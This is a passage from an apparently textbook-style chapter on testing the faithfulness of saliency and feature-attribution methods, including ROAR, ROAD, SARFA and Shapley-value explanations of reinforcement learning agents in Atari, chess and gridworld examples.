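A value of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in these experiments was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over 10,000 images may therefore be a poor guide to which method to trust for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network, so they present this as proof that the tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

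### Retraining after removal

A deletion test also produces off-distribution inputs, so the output may drop because the image has become strange and not because it has lost anything important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

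1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution.

A control experiment shows why retraining matters. The original network classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. After the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy was 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

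They also tried artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and ranked those four last, the worst possible ranking. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 versions of gradient methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. These are some of the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

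| How pixels were chosen for removal | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Squared gradients, averaged over noisy copies of the image | 11.1% |
| Variance of gradients over noisy copies | 10.4% |

The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random. The benchmark didn't include occlusion, LIME, RISE or SHAP, so we can't tell from the table how they would do.

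When several features carry the same information, accuracy in ROAR may not fall until all of them are removed. The result also describes the retrained network rather than the original one, as with other uses of retraining.

### Information in the shape of the gaps

Even the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the correct class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR removes it, but the new network can learn which side the object was on from the position of the gap. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good attribution gets a bad result.

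This leak was measured by training networks on the patterns alone, without any of the original colours. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on complete images.

ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the gaps hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves the averaging equations for all the missing pixels together. It uses only the remaining pixels, so the original colours of the removed ones can't affect the filled-in values, as they would with an ordinary blur.

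Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the classifier, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so they were unrelated. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Without retraining, testing one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes.

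The shape of the removed area causes a second problem. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo removed 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using a model to choose which pixels to remove. Retrained networks still reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from nearby pixels, but a large block can hide the whole bird.

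Smooth saliency maps produce block-like gaps, which gives them an advantage in these tests that is unrelated to the model. When Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, which can't add information about the network, results improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. This advantage may help explain why the two best methods in the ImageNet table scored well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that those methods' maps tended to remove whole objects.

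Perturbation methods may benefit in the same way. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test in which Extremal Perturbations, a later form of Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks, was among the best methods and slightly ahead of the paper's own. The researchers suspected that Extremal Perturbations did better because its maps were smooth, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own.

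Song and colleagues also give an example with two independent coins, where the correct label is the value of the first. Suppose an attribution correctly reports which coin each model relies on, and half the models rely on the second. Removing the second coin leaves the label easy to predict. An attribution that always names the first coin would get a better ROAR result, although it contains no information about any model. ROAR therefore measures which features are informative about the label, and these may differ from the features the model uses.

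### High insertion scores by another route

The tests so far consider only the network's input and output. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that the features an attribution highlights can control the output through internal computation that had little to do with the original prediction.

They built a method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), that directly maximises the insertion result. It uses gradients to find masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of an image, each mask containing the smaller ones, and averages them into a saliency map. On ImageNet, it easily beat the other methods on insertion:

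| Method | Insertion, VGG16 network | Insertion, ResNet50 network | Share surviving, VGG16 | Share surviving, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| EQO | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The last two columns come from a test of the network's internals. For each original image, Zhang and McMillan switched off internal channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the predicted class, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with the same channels off. EQO kept about 80% of its score, so most of its effect didn't depend on the channels that had supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels barely affected any method, so the number of missing channels can't explain the results.

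EQO could also make convolutional networks predict a requested class from a completely black image, with success rates between 93% and 100%. A black image contains no pattern, so the masks must have created the one that the networks recognised. EQO's deletion results were poor as well, which is a reason to report both tests.

To fix this, Zhang and McMillan added a filter that blocks any optimisation step that would push the network's internal values further from those for the original image. The strictest version cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% or less. It still had better ImageNet insertion results than any of the existing methods they tested.

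RISE and Extremal Perturbations lost most of their score when the channels were switched off, so they show no sign of exploiting the insertion test as EQO does. But the internal test has no threshold for calling an attribution faithful, and switching channels off can put the network into an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, a similar test that hid image patches gave EQO 0.45 and two established methods 0.46 and 0.47, so it couldn't distinguish EQO from them.

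### Randomising the model's weights

A simpler check is whether the scores depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. They did this for the whole network, for one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the output layer back towards the input. For the linear model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new attribution. If a map barely changes when the weights are randomized, it can't help anyone debug the model.

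*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that fail the test. A related test compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, and these should also look different.

Perturbation methods compute their scores from the model's outputs, so they usually pass a test that changes the weights and therefore the outputs. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that every method it compared, including its own Shapley-based one, passed on a synthetic dataset. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. Marginal Shapley values for the two coins would also change with the model, even though those for *g* had opposite signs because of an input that never occurs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a large change in the maps as a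 sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which is more than the test can show.

### Cases with a known answer

For OR, AND and the two coins, we could compare scores with a formula. Researchers try to do the same for neural networks by generating data in which they know which features determine the label. Khakzar and colleagues point out that a network trained on such data may still rely on something else. Tomsett and colleagues tried images made by known rules, but this limited them to very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to how larger models would behave in the same tests.

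Khakzar and colleagues instead generate the features from the trained network. They start with random noise and adjust a small patch until the network outputs class A. They then create a second patch that produces class B without changing the output for class A, whether or not the first patch is present. An attribution for class A should give the second patch no credit. In another set-up, they create two patches, either of which produces the same output alone as both do together, and expect an attribution to give them equal credit.

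These tests establish what the network responds to, but some of the expected answers depend on the principle chosen for assigning credit. In the equal-credit test, the network computes a logical OR, so either patch is enough to produce the response. Occlusion gives both patches a score of zero, which correctly describes the effect of removing either one alone, but it fails the test because each patch is supposed to receive half the credit. The patches are also artificial, so a method that passes may do worse on ordinary photographs.

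### When methods disagree

Practitioners often have to choose between attribution methods without any of these tests. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. For most, disagreement meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all said that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

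The researchers based six measures on these answers. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both. They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets.

The methods disagreed more on news text than on tables. For most pairs of methods, under 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank. On criminal records with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Because LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large regions and both rely on linear fits, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement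 between unrelated methods would be.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

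*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more. This may make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two methods is correct, because each satisfies different axioms and the user has to decide which axioms matter.

### Matching the test to the claim

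A test is most convincing when the claim stays close to what the test measures. If an engineer claims only that a grey square over a dog's face lowers the probability of "dog", measuring that probability is enough, and using the same grey square again isn't circular. The broader claim that the classifier relies on faces in ordinary photographs needs evidence from other images and other ways of replacing the face.

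| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Removing or restoring features in this order, with this replacement, changes the output quickly | Whether another replacement would give the same order |
| ROAR | The highest-scoring pixels carry information about the label that is hard to recover from the rest | Whether the original model used that information |
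| ROAD | The order also holds when the gaps are hard to detect | Whether the result comes from smooth maps |
| Switching off internal channels | The highlighted features act through channels that supported the original prediction | How much dependence is enough |
| Randomising weights | The scores depend on what the model learned | Whether they describe it correctly |
| Known answers | The method gives the expected scores in a controlled case | Whether it does so on natural inputs |
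| Agreement between methods | The finding survives the differences between those methods | Whether they share an error |

The engineer could cover the dog's face with a grey square, then fill the same area from neighbouring pixels instead, and compare the effects with those of covering random blocks of the same size. If only the grey square over the face has a large effect, the classifier may be reacting to the square rather than to the missing face.

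## Explaining one action of an agent

We can explain a single action by treating the agent's policy as a classifier, with the state in place of the photograph and the actions in place of the labels. The calculation does not include anything that happens after the action.

The difficult part is choosing which output to explain. Action values rank the actions, but they also predict how much reward the agent will collect. The can-collecting robot recharges when its battery is low because recharging has the highest of its three action values. Suppose it also detects a party in the office, which adds 1 to all three values. The party greatly increases the predicted reward, but the robot still recharges because the ranking is the same.

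Researchers measure different effects of a perturbation on an agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists ten works that perturb images to explain agents' actions. Four measure changes in the policy and the state value, four measure changes in action values, and one uses the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average alternative. The tenth compares existing methods.

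### Three scores for the same action

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play Atari video games. Each agent's network outputs a logit for every action and an estimate of the state value. The researchers wanted to avoid the edges that a grey square adds, so they blurred a small region of the current frame *I*:

*I*′ = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + blur(*I*) ⊙ *M*

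The mask *M* is largest at the chosen point and fades with distance. If the region contains the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels and makes its position less certain. Each region gets one score for the policy and one for the state value:

policy score = ½ × Σ (logit − logit after blurring)², summed over all actions

value score = ½ × (*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*′))²

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes about 256 runs for an 80 × 80 frame. They drew the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red.

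Squaring the changes hides whether a region raised or lowered the output. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, keep the sign. Their features are whole objects, such as a ghost or a cherry in Ms. Pac-Man, which they find by matching small template images against the screen. They paint over one object at a time in the background colour and compute

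score(*o*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *Q*(*s* without *o*, *a*)

where *a* is the action the agent chose. This is ordinary occlusion, with the chosen action's value as the output. They call an object with a positive score "good", because the agent expects more reward when it is present, and an object with a negative score "bad".

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object in *Explain Your Move* that both methods highlight features unrelated to the action. Their example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so both methods give it a high score.

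Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), first converts the action values into shares with the softmax function, then measures how much the chosen action *â* loses when a feature is removed:

*P*(*s*,*a*) = exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*,*b*)), summed over all actions *b*

Δ*p* = *P*(*s*,*â*) − *P*(*s*′,*â*)

If every value falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δ*p* is zero. SARFA also checks whether the removal changes how the other actions compare with each other. It leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the rest before and after the removal, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δ*p* and a number *K* that shrinks as *D* grows:

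*K* = 1 / (1 + *D*)

score = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low.

Suppose an agent has three actions with values 3, 1 and 1, and chooses the one worth 3. The table shows the scores of four features, with the action values used as logits for Greydanus's policy score.

| Feature removed | Action values afterwards | Iyer | Greydanus, policy | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
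| A | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.62 |
| D | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |

Feature A is like the party or the white queen. Removing A lowers the value of every action by 2, and the agent chooses as before. Removing B lowers only the chosen action's value by 2, which leaves a three-way tie, so of these two features only B is relevant to the choice. Iyer's score is the same for both, and Greydanus's is three times as high for A. For SARFA, the chosen action's share starts at 0.79, stays there without A, and falls to 0.33 without B. The other two actions remain equal to each other when B is removed, so *K* is 1 and the score of B is 2 × 0.45 / 1.45, or 0.62.

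Greydanus's score for A comes entirely from using logits. Removing A does not change the probabilities of the three actions, so the same formula applied to probabilities would give 0 for A and 0.15 for B. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because the maps looked sharper.

C and D show what SARFA leaves out. Removing B lowers the value of the chosen action, whereas removing C raises the values of the alternatives. SARFA can't distinguish these cases because the softmax depends only on the differences between action values. Iyer's score does distinguish them, but it is zero for C, even though removing C would make the agent indifferent between the three actions.

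Whether D should count is debatable. In the chess example, removing a black pawn on c6 makes moving the bishop to b4 more valuable but doesn't change the value of moving it to b6. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant to the move Stockfish played, but it is relevant to someone who asks why Stockfish didn't move the bishop to b4. The formula doesn't fully resolve this. For D, the factor *K* lowers the score only from 0.48 to 0.45, and with just two actions *K* is always 1.

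SARFA also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten raises B's score from 0.62 to 0.80, and dividing every reward by ten lowers it to 0.09, though neither changes which action is best. A map based on a chess evaluation in pawns would therefore differ from one based on the same evaluation in hundredths of a pawn.

### Agents with a planted flaw

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents with a flaw they had created. They added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to show the action a strong agent would most probably take, and trained new agents to imitate that agent. For a control group, the hint pixels were random. After three million frames, all the new agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly separated the groups in all three games, because only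 the agents with useful hints had high saliency at the hint pixels.

Then 31 students watched videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, first without the maps and then with them. The researchers asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

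The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18 after they saw the maps. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some might have changed their answers on a second viewing even without the maps. Their written comments suggest that the maps made the difference, since the students generally said they had switched after seeing that one agent relied on "the green dots". With the maps, 21 of the 31 correctly named the hint pixels as that agent's main source of information.

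This is good evidence that the method can find a dependence on a small, isolated region. But hint pixels are an easy case, because they nearly determine the action on their own. The agents in this study also remembered earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. An agent that remembers where the ball was may barely respond when the ball is blurred, so a low score doesn't show that the agent is ignoring the ball.

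To examine the memory itself, the researchers shrank its values by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called the result preliminary, because the policy may be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Whether the maps help people

Iyer and colleagues tested whether object saliency maps help people predict an agent's actions. Forty participants watched short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, each of which stopped just before an important turn. Half the participants then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. Participants with maps predicted 58.0% of the turns correctly and those with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

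The results varied widely between clips, which the averages don't show. In one clip, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted the cherry, which most human players would probably choose. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted the pellets. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The maps lacked the walls of the maze and didn't identify the objects, so Iyer and colleagues see the two kinds of picture as complementary. They didn't test a group that had both.

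Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped players, while the other two kinds made them less accurate than having no map. The paper is inconsistent about Iyer's maps. The text describes them as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but in the table, players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with them as with no map, and took longer. According to the introduction, SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing approaches, figures that are also hard to reconcile with the table. The comparison between SARFA and no map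 is the most useful part of the study, though the paper gives no margins of error.

Even if reliable, this result would show only that the maps help players. A map for the correct move works as a hint because it draws attention to the pieces in the tactic, but that doesn't establish that Stockfish's choice depended on those pieces.

The same applies to a second test, in which three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the experts' markings with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measures plausibility. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) points out that such a comparison tests the maps against human reasoning and not the agent's.

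Puri and colleagues list other limits. Removing pieces can't show the importance of an empty square, although an open file is often the reason a move works. Some removals produce impossible states, such as a board without a king or a game of Pong without a paddle. SARFA removes one feature at a time, so it has the same problem with redundant features as occlusion.

### The forecast and the choice need different maps

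Huber and colleagues compared five methods without using human judges: occlusion, Greydanus's policy score, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and explained 1,000 states from each game. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that outputs a value for each action. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and used the best of those that took no more than about three seconds per map.

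They ran an insertion test, uncovering the highest-scoring pixels first, and measured two outputs. For the forecast, they used the chosen action's value, divided by its value in the complete state. For the choice, they used the advantage:

advantage = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − average of *Q*(*s*,*b*) over all actions *b*

In the example with three actions, removing A leaves the advantage at 4/3, while removing B lowers it to 0. Like SARFA, the advantage therefore isolates a removal's effect on the choice of action.

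The test started from either a black screen or random pixels. These are the average results for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better. The bottom row is for maps of random numbers.

| Method and replacement | Forecast, black start | Forecast, random start | Choice, black start | Choice, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
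| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus, blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With the right replacement, occlusion was best for the forecast and SARFA was best for the choice. The on-screen score illustrates why, because it indicates how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. In Ms. Pac-Man, every other method frequently highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did.

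The replacement mattered as much as the method. Occlusion with black was far ahead on the forecast when the test started from a black screen, but worse than a random map when it started from random pixels. Occlusion with grey showed the opposite pattern. Blurring, which is supposed to avoid this dependence on colour, behaved much like grey. The background in these games is mostly black, so painting an object black deletes it. In a game with a bright background, the same black patch would look like a new object.

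Some of the winners' advantage comes from the design of the test. Black occlusion does well on a test that starts from black, and SARFA, which compares the chosen action with the alternatives, does well when the output measured is that same comparison. The results also varied greatly from state to state, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for occlusion's 3.08. In Breakout, where the variation was largest, LIME did best on most measures. For the choice with a random start, random maps beat all the original methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders, although grey occlusion and blurred SARFA later did better.

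In the benchmark, Huber and colleagues also found that maps based on Greydanus's formula changed relatively little when they randomised the weights of the network's output layer, which has the most direct effect on the decision. Replacing the blur with black hardly changed this result. Measuring only the chosen action's value, instead of the squared change over all actions, made the maps depend much more on those weights. This supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that the formula isn't specific to the action.

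Huber and colleagues advise choosing the question before the method. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA with black replacement is suited to finding which objects mattered to the agent's choice of action, and occlusion with black to finding which mattered to its evaluation of the state. They also warn against adjusting the settings until a map looks reasonable, since that favors maps for being plausible.

Such comparisons are still uncommon. Saulières counts 238 papers directly within explainable reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them compare their explanations with those of other methods in the field.

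In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the pixel scores within each object and average the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs. This combines explanations of single actions into a profile of the agent, which they compare across four training algorithms. Their main method passes scores backwards through the network, and they repeated the key results with gradients and with Greydanus's blur.

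Using the same inputs throughout also helps to separate changes in the agent from features of the picture, such as an object's size or sharp edges. Beylier and colleagues caution that different methods can produce different maps, and that a profile alone can't establish that the policy uses an object. So they also change the game and measure how the agent's play responds. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) similarly consider saliency maps a way to form hypotheses about an agent's strategy rather than establish them.

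### Why this action and not another

Many questions about an action compare it with an alternative. A chess player may want to know why an engine chose one move over another, and can't always tell from a list of important pieces.

One answer that is easy to compute from action values uses the difference between the values of the two actions, *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *Q*(*s*,*b*), as the output. In the example, that difference starts at 2 for either alternative. Removing A leaves both differences at 2, and removing B or C reduces both to 0. Removing D reduces the difference to 0 for the second action but leaves it at 2 for the third. D therefore explains why the agent didn't take the second action, but not why it didn't take the third. SARFA's single score of 0.45 combines the two answers.

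In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) also score each feature separately for every action. They assign each feature to the action it supports most, and predict that the agent will take the action with the most features. They rate an attribution by how well these predictions match the agent's actions. On several Atari games, perturbation methods predicted the agents' actions better than the alternatives, including gradients.

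This test requires knowledge of the game but no human judge. In Ms. Pac-Man, food on the far side of the maze often had a high score, so Chen and colleagues gave more weight to features that the agent could reach soon. A good result therefore reflects both the attribution and the distance rule.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) removes pieces in combination and computes Shapley values for the engine's evaluation of the position. This helps with redundant pieces, because two knights that protect the same bishop can share the credit. But the values explain the evaluation, not the choice of move, so a piece like the white queen can still score highly when it has no bearing on the next move. The removals break the rules of chess, but they are still meaningful because players have long asked how a position would change without a certain piece.

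*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compares two candidate moves and looks for chess ideas, such as a passed pawn or a trapped piece, that become true after one move but not the other. A move is often good because of positions several turns later, which this method takes into account and which removing pieces from the current board can miss. The evaluation measures whether the ideas also distinguish good continuations from bad ones in unseen lines of play, but not whether the engine's own calculation uses them. A successful explanation may therefore help a player understand why the move is good without describing how the engine found it.

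### Routes, robots and language models

Outside games, the output to be explained may take more work to define. A delivery-planning policy chooses the next stop from a list, much as a classifier chooses a label. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tests attributions for such policies by perturbing the highest-scoring stop, which changed the policy's decision in about 47% to 52% of steps.

A changed decision is easy to understand, but how often decisions change can be misleading. For one type of network, perturbing the top stop changed 27% of the decisions even when the weights were random. The log-probability of the original choice then fell by only 0.01 on average, compared with 6.18 for the trained network. The random policy probably gave the stops almost equal probabilities, so a tiny disturbance was enough to change its decision. It is safer to report both numbers. In the same paper,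 three gradient-based methods had almost equal results on this test but highlighted different kinds of features, so a good result doesn't single out one explanation.

A robot arm's policy outputs numbers that describe a movement instead of choosing from a list of actions, so the investigator has to reduce those numbers to one before computing a score. *STAR* (2026) does this for a policy that plans several movements at once. It averages the movements, measures how far the average goes in its original direction, and uses gradients to find the pixels that affect this distance.

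How the action is reduced to one number determines what the map can show. Suppose the arm moves one unit to the right, but moves one unit to the right and one unit up when a cup is covered. If the score measures only the change in rightward movement, the cup scores zero, although the arm may now miss its target. Greydanus's squared change would give the cup a positive score, but wouldn't show the direction of the change.

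For an agent built on a language model, an action may be a command or a tool call, and the features may be earlier steps in the agent's history. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method that lets an investigator ask about a particular relation between an action and the earlier steps. The method ranked the steps less accurately when the researchers asked only which visible step was the source of the action, without naming a relation, and least accurately when they asked about a different relation. An action can therefore have several correct attributions, depending on the question.

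The method uses gradients and needs two forward passes and one backward pass through a model, while the perturbation methods it was compared with need about 41 to 64 forward passes. It also ranked the steps better, though the older methods couldn't take the question into account. The model that computes the scores can be different from the one that acted and doesn't have to reproduce the action, so the method can be used to audit an agent whose model is inaccessible. But the scores then describe how a second model connects the action to the history, and the agent may have acted on something else.

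## Explaining an agent's action, its reward or its forecast of reward

Hiding a feature from an agent can change what it does, how much reward it collects and how much reward it predicts. These three effects can differ in size and sign. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat them as separate targets of explanation, called behaviour, outcome and prediction. Behaviour and prediction roughly match the choice and the forecast that Huber and colleagues measured in Atari games. Outcome also includes what happens after the action.

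The SVERL framework (Shapley values for explaining reinforcement learning) gives each feature of a state a Shapley value for each target. The three calculations differ only in the coalition value.

### Three coalition values

SVERL mainly uses conditional replacement. The matching cases are the states that the agent's policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The coalition values for a state *s* are:

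behaviour: *v*(*C*) = average of π(*a*|*s*′) over visited states *s*′ that match *s* in *C*

outcome: *v*(*C*) = expected return from *s* if the agent uses those averaged probabilities whenever it is in *s*, and its normal policy elsewhere

prediction: *v*(*C*) = average of *V̂*(*s*′) over visited states *s*′ that match *s* in *C*

Here π(*a*|*s*′) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*′, and *V̂* is the agent's or an observer's estimate of the state value. For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, the average action replaces the probability.

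The can-collecting robot has only one feature, its battery gauge, so the gauge's Shapley value is the difference between showing and hiding it. The robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, and under this policy it spends two thirds of its steps with a high battery. If we hide the gauge while the battery is low, the averaged policy therefore searches with probability 2/3 and recharges with probability 1/3.

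| Target, with a low battery | Gauge visible | Gauge hidden | Score of the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of recharging | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Outcome: expected return | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Prediction: forecast of the return | 1.6 | 2.67 | −1.07 |

The reading "low" makes the robot recharge. It also raises the return, because without it the robot would often search and need rescuing. But it lowers the forecast, because a robot with a low battery is likely to collect fewer cans. A report that the gauge "contributed −1.07" would be correct, but a reader could easily think the robot would do better without a gauge.

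Beechey and colleagues justify the averaged policy by proving that, of all the policies that know only the features in *C*, it has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities. The outcome score therefore measures what the agent loses when it follows the closest approximation to its original policy that doesn't use the missing features. They decided against retraining an agent on the remaining features because the new agent would be solving a different problem and might behave nothing like the original, especially if the original was far from optimal.

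### Why explaining the value function isn't enough

Before SVERL, researchers had applied the SHAP software to agents that control power grids, traffic lights and drones. Some explained the policy and others the value function. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use an example called Gridworld-A to show that an attribution for the value function doesn't identify which features help the agent to do well.

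The grid is two squares wide and three high, and both squares in the top row are goals. The agent starts in either bottom square with equal probability. Every move costs 1 and reaching a goal earns 10, with no discounting. The best action is always to go north, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. The features are the agent's *x* and *y* coordinates. For state 1, the bottom left square, the coalition values are:

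| Coordinates known | *Q* for going north, averaged over matching states | Return the agent would get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.5 | 8 |
| *x* only | 8.5 | 8 |
| *y* only | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |
| **Shapley values of *x* and *y*** | **0 and −0.5** | **0 and 0** |

Without *y*, the agent could be in either row, so the average is 8.5. Learning that it is in the bottom row lowers the average to 8, whether or not *x* is known, so *y* gets −0.5. But the agent goes north in every state it visits, so hiding *y* from it doesn't change its action, and it still collects 8.

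An attribution for a value function always holds the policy fixed. *V* and *Q* give the expected return of an agent that sees every feature. Averaging them over several states gives the best guess of an observer who doesn't know the agent's state, but the agent still knows it. An agent that couldn't see one of those features might act differently and collect a different return, and no average of the original values includes that effect.

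Noughts and crosses shows the opposite error, where the attribution misses something important. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every state has a value of zero. Suppose the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must block the third square. An attribution for *V* gives all nine squares a score of zero, because the average of zeros is zero whichever squares are known. The outcome scores are highest for the two noughts, because if the agent couldn't see them, it would be more likely to play elsewhere and lose.

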